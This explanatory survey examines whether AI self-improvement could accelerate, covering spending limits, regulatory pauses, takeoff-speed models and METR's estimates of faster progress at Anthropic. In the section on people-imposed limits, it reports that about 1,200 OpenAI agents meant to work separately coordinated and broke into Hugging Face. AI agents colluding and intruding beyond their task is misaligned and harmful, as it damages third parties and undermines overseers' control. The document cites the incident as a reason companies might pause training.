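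Five firms account for most of the investment in AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter (2026) put these firms' capital spending at $155 billion in 2022 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026, an increase of about 49 per cent a year. The 2026 figure is about 2.5 per cent of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion. If spending kept growing at that rate while the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach a tenth of output in less than four years. Well before it absorbed the whole economy, it would be competing with other uses for workers, electricity and savings.

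Computing power can grow faster than spending because each dollar buys more computing over time. If spending rises by 50 per cent a year and computing per dollar rises by 40 per cent, the computing power a company buys each year roughly doubles. But once spending can grow no faster than the economy, hardware improvements have to provide nearly all the growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this "running out of GDP" and list it among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration.

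A company could reach its own limit much sooner. Technologik quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explaining why he can't "buy $1 trillion a year of compute in 2027" even though revenue might keep growing tenfold. Companies have to commit to chips and data centres before they know what they will earn. If a company with revenue of $100 billion orders $1 trillion of computing because it expects tenfold growth, and revenue grows only fivefold, it has $500 billion to pay for the order. Caution about such losses can slow the economic loop even if the optimistic forecast proves right.

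The main reply is that AI could make the economy grow much faster, which would make far more spending affordable. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, investment growing at the same 49 per cent a year would take just over ten years to reach a tenth of output. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe results from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, in which growth surges more easily than they expected and supports much larger investments. They contrast this with the view of economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2 per cent over ten years.

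So far there is little sign of AI-driven growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine-tenths reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey is weak evidence about AI systems that could do most kinds of work, since no firm has used one, but it is better evidence that faster growth will not pay for the next few years of investment. That money would have to come from AI companies' revenue or from investors.

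Firms' heavy spending does not settle the question either. Wachter and Wachter infer firms' expectations from the growth in their capital spending, and find that this growth fits a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This method measures investors' beliefs, and investors have sometimes been wrong about new technologies.

The economic loop also depends on broad capabilities that the software loop does not need. If data shortages limit those capabilities, AI companies will have less money to buy chips when their automated researchers need them most.

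Technologik accepts that production could, in principle, grow very fast without waiting for consumers to buy the extra output, because machines could reinvest it in data centres and robots for other machines. In the essay's example, someone asks an AI system to cure Alzheimer's disease. The system orders a new data centre, the builder orders copper and steel, and the metal supplier orders a power station. All of this could happen with hardly any human customers, but the companies would still need land, grid connections and permits, and the cure would still need trials.

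AI might find ways around some of these obstacles, as the Indian pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it invented much cheaper ways to make drugs. Technologik observes that this still took years of trial and error and of dealing with regulators. The example supports the view that the economic loop would be slower, though people did all the inventing in that case.

### Limits that people impose

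Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The $85 billion is about a ninth of what the five largest investors expect to spend in 2026 alone. That is too little to stop the growth of computing power, but opposition could spread, and some of the cancelled projects may have been in places with unusually good access to electricity.

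Governments could also limit AI development directly. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring safety measures before a company continues, limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Unlike a shortage of chips, a rule that let capability double only once a year would, if enforced, cap the pace of improvement however strong the feedback loop became. They warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

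A company could also pause its own work. After a serious incident, for instance, it might stop training new models until it had better safeguards. Chan and colleagues describe one such incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated with each other and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

While a pause lasts, it is a complete bottleneck, because extra chips or AI labour cannot make up for it. But it is not evidence about how hard improvements are to find, and it leaves r and σ unchanged. If efficiency doubles every six months and a company stops all research for two weeks, it reaches each later milestone two weeks late but progresses at the same rate as before. It loses less time if it stops only some training, because its researchers can keep developing ideas to use afterwards.

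A company can end its own pause in a day, unlike a chip shortage, which nobody can end just by deciding to. It has a strong reason to end the pause if competitors keep training, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to verify that everyone complies with any agreement to slow down. The effects of some decisions take much longer to reverse. If a town rejects a data centre and changes its mind two years later, the developer still has to build it, so computing capacity can remain limited after the political obstacle is gone.

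Unlike most of the other bottlenecks, political limits may also respond to AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the Trump administration reacted to Mythos after mostly leaving AI companies alone. If more capable systems cause more alarming incidents, restrictions could tighten as progress speeds up, slowing the self-improvement loop. Competition between countries could instead lead each government to lift its restrictions for fear of falling behind.

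## How fast and how far could progress go before it slowed?

According to two published estimates, if AI systems took over all AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and several years of progress could happen in one. Both estimates rely heavily on guesses. Training runs and slow experiments could make the acceleration more gradual, and nobody knows how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips.

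The total gain from an acceleration depends on how long it lasts as well as how fast it is. A company that worked 12 times as fast for six months would make six years of progress at the old pace, while one that worked three times as fast for three years would make nine. The gain can be large even if the pace does not keep rising. Ord points out that research at a constant ten times human speed would bring a decade of progress every year, which he thinks could be dangerous in itself.

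### How soon the pace could rise tenfold

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if AI systems did all the research and no other bottleneck appeared. They use the Jones equation with Ho and Whitfill's average values, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^0.39, where A is efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

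For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long training efficiency now takes to double through software improvements alone. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

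The pace rises slowly at first and has only tripled after about a year. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the company makes only about 3.4 years' worth of software progress in the 17 months. But if the equation still held after that, efficiency would reach infinity within another two months, so what happens next depends on limits that the calculation leaves out.

The result also depends on λ, and Ho and Whitfill consider a value of 1.40 unrealistic. The table shows the result for other values of λ, with the first doubling still taking 4.5 months.

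| λ | r | Doublings needed | Time until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 9 | 17 months |
| 1 | 1.39 | 12 | 23 months |
| 1 | 1.2 | 20 | 37 months |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 24 | 44 months |

In the last row, efficiency rises almost 17 million-fold before progress is ten times as fast as it is today. Software might reach its limits before then, in which case the pace would never rise tenfold.

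Chan and colleagues' starting point is cautious in one respect, because they assume that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, with no immediate jump in speed from full automation. If millions of AI researchers made progress several times as fast from the first day, every later step would also come sooner.

### Training runs

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of efficiency takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. But training a leading model can take three months or more, so at this pace a company would discover better training methods before it finished training a model with the previous ones. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much such delays would matter.

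The company could respond by making its training runs shorter. If efficiency doubled every month, a model that takes three months to train with today's methods would take six weeks with next month's. If the company waited a month before starting, it would have the same model two weeks sooner.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration but not prevent it. Its central guess is that, without retraining, efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

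With retraining, the company must also halve its training time to double the overall pace. It can use one further doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The overall pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if the pace would have doubled after one doubling of efficiency, it now takes two.

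The argument assumes that a company finishes improving its methods before it starts training. In practice, its researchers can keep improving them during a training run, so the delay could be smaller. The delay could be much larger if the company can't spread training across enough chips to shorten the run.

The argument also assumes that automation is gradual, so that training runs are already short by the time AI systems do all the research. Forethought used a second model to study what would happen if full automation came suddenly. In this model, efficiency is doubling about once a month when automation is complete, and the company divides its compute equally between research and retraining. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency reaches infinity in the model.

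| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the takeoff last about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Forethought concludes that a takeoff is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless companies have already shortened their training runs or can greatly improve their models without retraining. These figures may be too low, because the company in the analysis keeps training a single AI model and never has to start from scratch.

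Companies can already improve a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run, and the benefits arrive almost at once. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord expects the fastest of these improvements to run out soon. An AI system might take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but he thinks the gains would be very unlikely to continue for long if the model itself stayed the same.

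### Research that has to happen in sequence

If 1,000 people need a year to double efficiency and λ is 0.5, the Jones equation implies that a million AI researchers of the same ability would need about 12 days, and a billion would need less than nine hours. But the equation sets no limit on parallel work. If the doubling requires 20 three-day experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before, it would take at least 60 days, however many researchers there were.

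Philip Trammell studies this limit in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). Research has bounded parallelizability if, at any given time, it has a maximum speed that adding researchers cannot raise.

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, historical estimates of r are enough in the usual model to show whether full automation would lead to an explosion. With bounded parallelizability, an r above one no longer guarantees an explosion, because the outcome also depends on another quantity. Past data may reveal little about this quantity, because no company has employed enough people to find out where the maximum lies.

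A limit on the pace of progress might only delay an acceleration if better software raises the limit. Suppose experiments take so long that researchers, however many there are, can double efficiency at most once every two months. Progress would settle at six doublings a year, a 64-fold annual gain, and stop accelerating. If AI systems then learned to get the same information from experiments half as long, the maximum would rise to 12 doublings a year. Progress would keep accelerating only if they went on finding such savings.

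A LessWrong post of the same name argues that standard models of an intelligence explosion, including Eth and Davidson's, neglect this problem. It adds that the criticism does not apply to an economic explosion, in which robots replace people in physical work and make resources cheaper and more plentiful.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related speed limit. Its model includes the time an improvement takes to make a successor AI better at research. It also includes a reproduction number, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If this number is above one, the effect of a small improvement grows over successive development cycles.

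If the reproduction number is 1.5, the effect of a small improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however much research a company does. That limit is 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles and about fivefold with three-month cycles. More researchers can bring the company closer to the limit but cannot raise it, so a company already near it would gain more from shortening its cycles than from adding researchers.

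### How much progress could fit into a year?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated both the total gain and the speed of a software-driven takeoff. They gave it about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

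Their simulation starts once AI passes their high threshold for full automation, with 900 times as much thinking for every researcher replaced. The stock of chips stays fixed. They measure progress in years at the recent pace, and attribute half of that pace to software and half to growing compute. The results depend on three quantities:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times |
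| Return to research (r) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Possible improvement in software efficiency before it reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 times |

The simulation draws many combinations of values from these ranges. As software approaches its limits, r falls, so progress eventually slows in every case. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and reaching the limits would take 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Software alone therefore cannot produce more than about 16 years of progress, even in the most extreme run.

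Much of the result seems to come from the assumed immediate speed-up. Because software accounts for only half of recent progress, it has to advance at six times its recent pace to bring three years of overall progress in one year, and at 20 times that pace to bring ten. If the speed-ups are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, about 60 per cent are above six and 17 per cent are above 20. These figures are close to Davidson and Houlden's results, even though the calculation assumes a constant pace after the first day. The headline probabilities therefore mostly reflect a judgement about how useful a huge number of fast AI researchers would be at the start, when they would still have to share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments.

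Estimates of the limits on software are also largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the answers. On LessWrong, one of the two called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

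A wider range could also include lower limits. If software could improve only a hundredfold after full automation, the total gain would equal about two years of progress, however fast it came.

### Growth that speeds up but stays finite

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, progress slows because AI systems run out of improvements to find. Ord thinks the acceleration could end earlier, while many improvements remain, because each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build.

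He also stresses that growth can keep speeding up without becoming infinite. If capability grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year and more than 80 million-fold in two years, but it would still be finite at every point.

Economic models of a takeoff usually leave out this possibility. They make the rate of improvement proportional to some power of current capability, A, and assume that improvements help research immediately. With a power above one, capability reaches infinity in finite time, and with a power of exactly one, it grows exponentially. Ord shows that other equations produce growth between these two cases. For example, suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little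 from each other's work. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A × log(A), so A grows faster than exponentially but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

Such cases are rare when improvements take effect continuously but normal when each generation takes a fixed time. Suppose each generation adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If improvements took effect continuously at the same rate, capability would reach infinity in the time one generation takes.

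Growth to infinity requires generation times to keep falling towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Some feedback loops take seconds, but designing a better pre-training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He expects each loop to have some minimum length.

Ord describes one path he finds plausible. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace that human researchers can sustain. As AI does more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher speed. Finally, as AI approaches a ceiling, progress slows and levels off.

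On this path, the growth rate stops rising well before the ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the growth rate keeps rising while r is above one, so the fastest progress can come much closer to the end. Ord gives no dates or probabilities, so his paper does not contradict theirs on how much progress could fit into a year. Even if every generation took at least three months, ten years of progress could still fit into one year, but each of the four generations would have to bring two and a half years' worth.

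### Where the ceiling might be

An intelligence explosion could end below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions could end at very different levels. Ord gives several possible reasons. Even the best possible neural network might be far less capable than some other kind of program running on the same chips. AI systems could lack the data to learn certain skills, or the first system in the process might have flaws that its successors could not overcome.

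In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current research approach, and this eventually ends the self-amplification. A major scientific advance could extend the limit and restart the self-amplification.

AI could become more capable even after its efficiency stops improving. Ord notes that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out gains in intelligence. He treats them as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also do research on becoming more intelligent. But even with unlimited efficiency, AI might level off on tasks that no program can check.

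The choice of measure also affects how impressive the same progress looks. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially, because Elo is based on the logarithm of those odds. METR's time horizon could even become infinite without infinite intelligence, if a model never failed at the kinds of task METR tests. That model could still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

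### From an accelerating curve to an S-curve

Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to build, each later generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and every generation doubles efficiency. With no minimum training time and no ceiling on efficiency, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months.

Now suppose that each generation must take at least two months because of training time. The first four generations are unaffected, but from the fifth onwards each takes two months. Efficiency then doubles six times a year.

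Finally, suppose efficiency also has a ceiling at 20 doublings, about a million times its starting level, and each generation's gain is proportional to the doublings that remain. The first generation brings a full doubling and the second 0.95 of a doubling. A generation that starts halfway to the ceiling, at ten doublings, brings half a doubling.

| Year | Doublings with no limits | Doublings with a two-month minimum | Doublings with a two-month minimum and a ceiling |
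|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Infinitely many | 5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | – | 6 | 3.7 |
| 4 | – | 6 | 2.7 |
| 5 | – | 6 | 2.0 |

The training delay stops progress from accelerating, but progress continues. The ceiling then slows it, which produces the S-shape on a logarithmic scale. Even so, efficiency rises about 65-fold in the first two years and about 22,000-fold in five.

The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. After 18 months, efficiency has doubled four times with no limits or with only the training delay, and 3.7 times with both the delay and the ceiling. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that growth is heading towards infinity. He recommends also tracking how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall. Governments could require AI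 companies to report generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

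## Is the feedback loop strong enough now?

The feedback loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on its own. AI systems are speeding up AI research, but most of the available figures suggest that the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. The most detailed calculation puts the loop at a little over half the strength it would need. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that doubling could occur whether or not the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

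### How much each gain in capability must add

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three steps. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research, r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have all grown roughly threefold a year. They set the last term at about 6.5, which means that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. This figure comes from data on training compute and relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise scores in the same way as more compute.

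They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, each ECI point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller than the condition requires. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that they produced four times as much with AI as they would have without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Meeting the condition would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

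The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only human labour, and research needs compute too. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort and can partly replace compute (σ = 1), quadrupling labour raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point. The staff were also describing their work with Mythos Preview, which may score differently from Opus 4.8. If it scored four points higher, the fourfold uplift would amount to 7 per cent per point.

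However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. Suppose the first eight points gave a 1.2-fold uplift and the next eight multiplied that by 3.3. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the later eight points would add about 15 per cent, enough to meet the condition.

### How reliable is the threshold?

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows how it changes under other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research effort triples every year.

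| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, at small scale) | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
| 3-fold (pre-training) | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

A gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough with the highest estimate of r. It would also be enough with an r of 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, because the threshold would then be about 8 per cent. But that estimate measures research effort by counting papers, while this calculation uses staff and compute. Using staff and compute to estimate r for OpenAI gave only about 0.96. Mixing the two methods could therefore make the loop look much stronger than it is.

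Company spending provides another way to estimate the gain per point. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, running 1 per cent more copies raises research effort by 1 per cent times the share of the budget spent on running them. If a tenth of the budget goes to running AI researchers, an ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. A 15 per cent gain would require spending at least half the budget on them. No company publishes this share, and the 15 to 30 per cent range combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

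Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite the same calibration, so their conclusion does not independently support it.

### Measured and reported productivity

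In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. They were slower with AI. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested tools much weaker than today's agents.

METR (2026) tried to update the result in February, but developers' reliance on AI made the experiment hard to run. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, the trial would understate AI's benefit. Developers using agents also had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they often did unrelated work while they waited. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably an unreliable measure of the real effect.

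Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's judgement of their own work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR distinguished how much faster people worked from how much more valuable their work was, and considers value closer to their contribution to AI progress. It expects measures of speed to be too high, partly because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

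AI companies report larger gains. The fourfold uplift at Anthropic is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. It still expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

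By autumn, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this is twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gathered the figure from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it is weaker evidence than a survey with a defined sample.

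### Why more code is not proportionally more research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that programming is only part of research.

The extra code is also usually worth less. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but if Anthropic would never have had an engineer spend four years on them, they were worth less than four years of work on its most important research.

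If a researcher does the most valuable tasks first, and total value rises with the square root of the number of tasks, completing eight times as many tasks produces about 2.8 times as much value. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar argument about the share of code that AI writes. Its author would expect engineers to be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. This reasoning could miss some benefits, since AI may let people attempt valuable projects that were previously impossible.

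People's attention limits the gains too. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Setting up and supervising AI systems took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn.

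Researchers also disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when people work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times what it observed.

The weight of labour in research effort could account for much of this disagreement. If software provides half of AI progress and computing power the other half, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. With λ and σ both at 1, tripling the pace of software improvement takes about five times as much labour if labour has two-thirds of the weight, and 27 times as much if it has one-third.

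### Is overall progress speeding up?

AI progress accelerated in 2024, but probably not because AI was doing the research. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI also cites a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and tested which better predicted held-back data. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which companies introduced before coding agents were doing much of their work.

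It is harder to tell whether progress accelerated again in 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic found that scores rose 1.86 times as fast from Opus 4.5 onwards as before, or 4.28 times as fast if the change is dated to Opus 4.6, the next model. The estimate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, which suggests that much of the apparent acceleration came from one release, Mythos Preview.

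Outsiders estimated that Mythos Preview did no better on Epoch AI's version of the index than the existing trend predicted. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. He gives Anthropic's more weight because he considers coding skills more important for starting a feedback loop. But that focus could also make Anthropic's index a poor measure of general progress.

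Anthropic's account changed during the year. In August, it said in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, it called an overall factor of two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and later said that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating.

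### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In conclusions published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

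The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

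The evidence of acceleration also depends on models that the public cannot use. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the results from released models alone. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less convincing. METR could study those models' scores, but outsiders cannot check them.

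METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of it, but considers this figure very uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025.

If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI accounts for about 40 per cent of current progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has claimed a larger share. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a September essay in which he said that recursive self-improvement was the main driver of AI advances.

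METR also found no convincing evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months. METR had access to internal data that most studies of bottlenecks lack, but it changed its view during the investigation and warned that it might have missed something. Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so other researchers cannot assess the reasoning. Even if no bottleneck appears within a year, one could still stop an acceleration later.

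METR's staff did not all agree on the results. They also cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, for which good benchmarks are easiest to build. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change.

### A weak loop can still double the pace

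A doubling of the pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of the loop is the product of the three terms. If that product is 0.5 and r is 1, each unit of progress from people and chips leads to another half unit through better AI researchers, which leads to another quarter, and so on. The total is two units, so progress settles at twice the pace it would have had without AI's help.

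The table shows the result for different gains in research effort per ECI point, assuming staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates.

| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 0.20 | 1.2 times |
| 6 per cent | 0.39 | 1.6 times |
| 9 per cent | 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 12 per cent | 0.78 | 4.5 times |
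| 15.4 per cent or more | 1 or more | Keeps rising |

If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling METR found, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In this model, that is a gain of about 6 per cent per point, less than half what self-sustaining acceleration requires. If Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, progress would gradually fade.

The employees' reports of a 12-fold uplift give a similar figure, about 6 per cent a point. This assumes that Anthropic's index, which was rising by about 15.5 points a year before late 2025, then rose 1.9 times as fast and so gained about 40 points between February 2025 and October 2026. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a higher figure, 9 per cent, from the earlier poll, so the newer reports don't show that each point now adds more uplift, though self-reports and scores from different indexes are too imprecise to rule it out.

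The estimate based on METR's findings assumes that the pace of progress has settled at its new level. If progress is still speeding up, the loop is stronger than estimated and may already be above the threshold. One year of data is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The clearest sign that the loop is above the threshold would be progress that kept speeding up while growth in staff and chips stayed the same or slowed.

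### What researchers expect

Researchers take recursive self-improvement seriously, but most of their published opinions do not address whether the feedback loop is strong enough today. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before; nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People can think a risk is severe and urgent without thinking it is likely, so those 20 did not necessarily expect an intelligence explosion.

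The sample also does not represent AI research as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published on self-improving AI or attended related workshops, and found ten of the participants through personal networks and recommendations. People who found the subject important were probably more likely to accept. The participants agreed that AI could improve itself recursively but disagreed about when it would. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

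One company researcher expected the early stage of automation to bring tools that "add 5x" to their coding speed. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about that size within a year. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from 2026 existed, so the participants' views may have changed.

In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave it 8 per cent. METR's later finding of a doubling at Anthropic makes a threefold acceleration look more plausible than it did in 2025, but does not settle the forecast because it is based on benchmark scores at one company.

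Some well-informed forecasts for 2026 were also too low if METR's central estimate is right. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about full automation and does not imply a 60 per cent chance of self-sustaining acceleration, because a system could meet his definition even if each successor took longer to build than the last.
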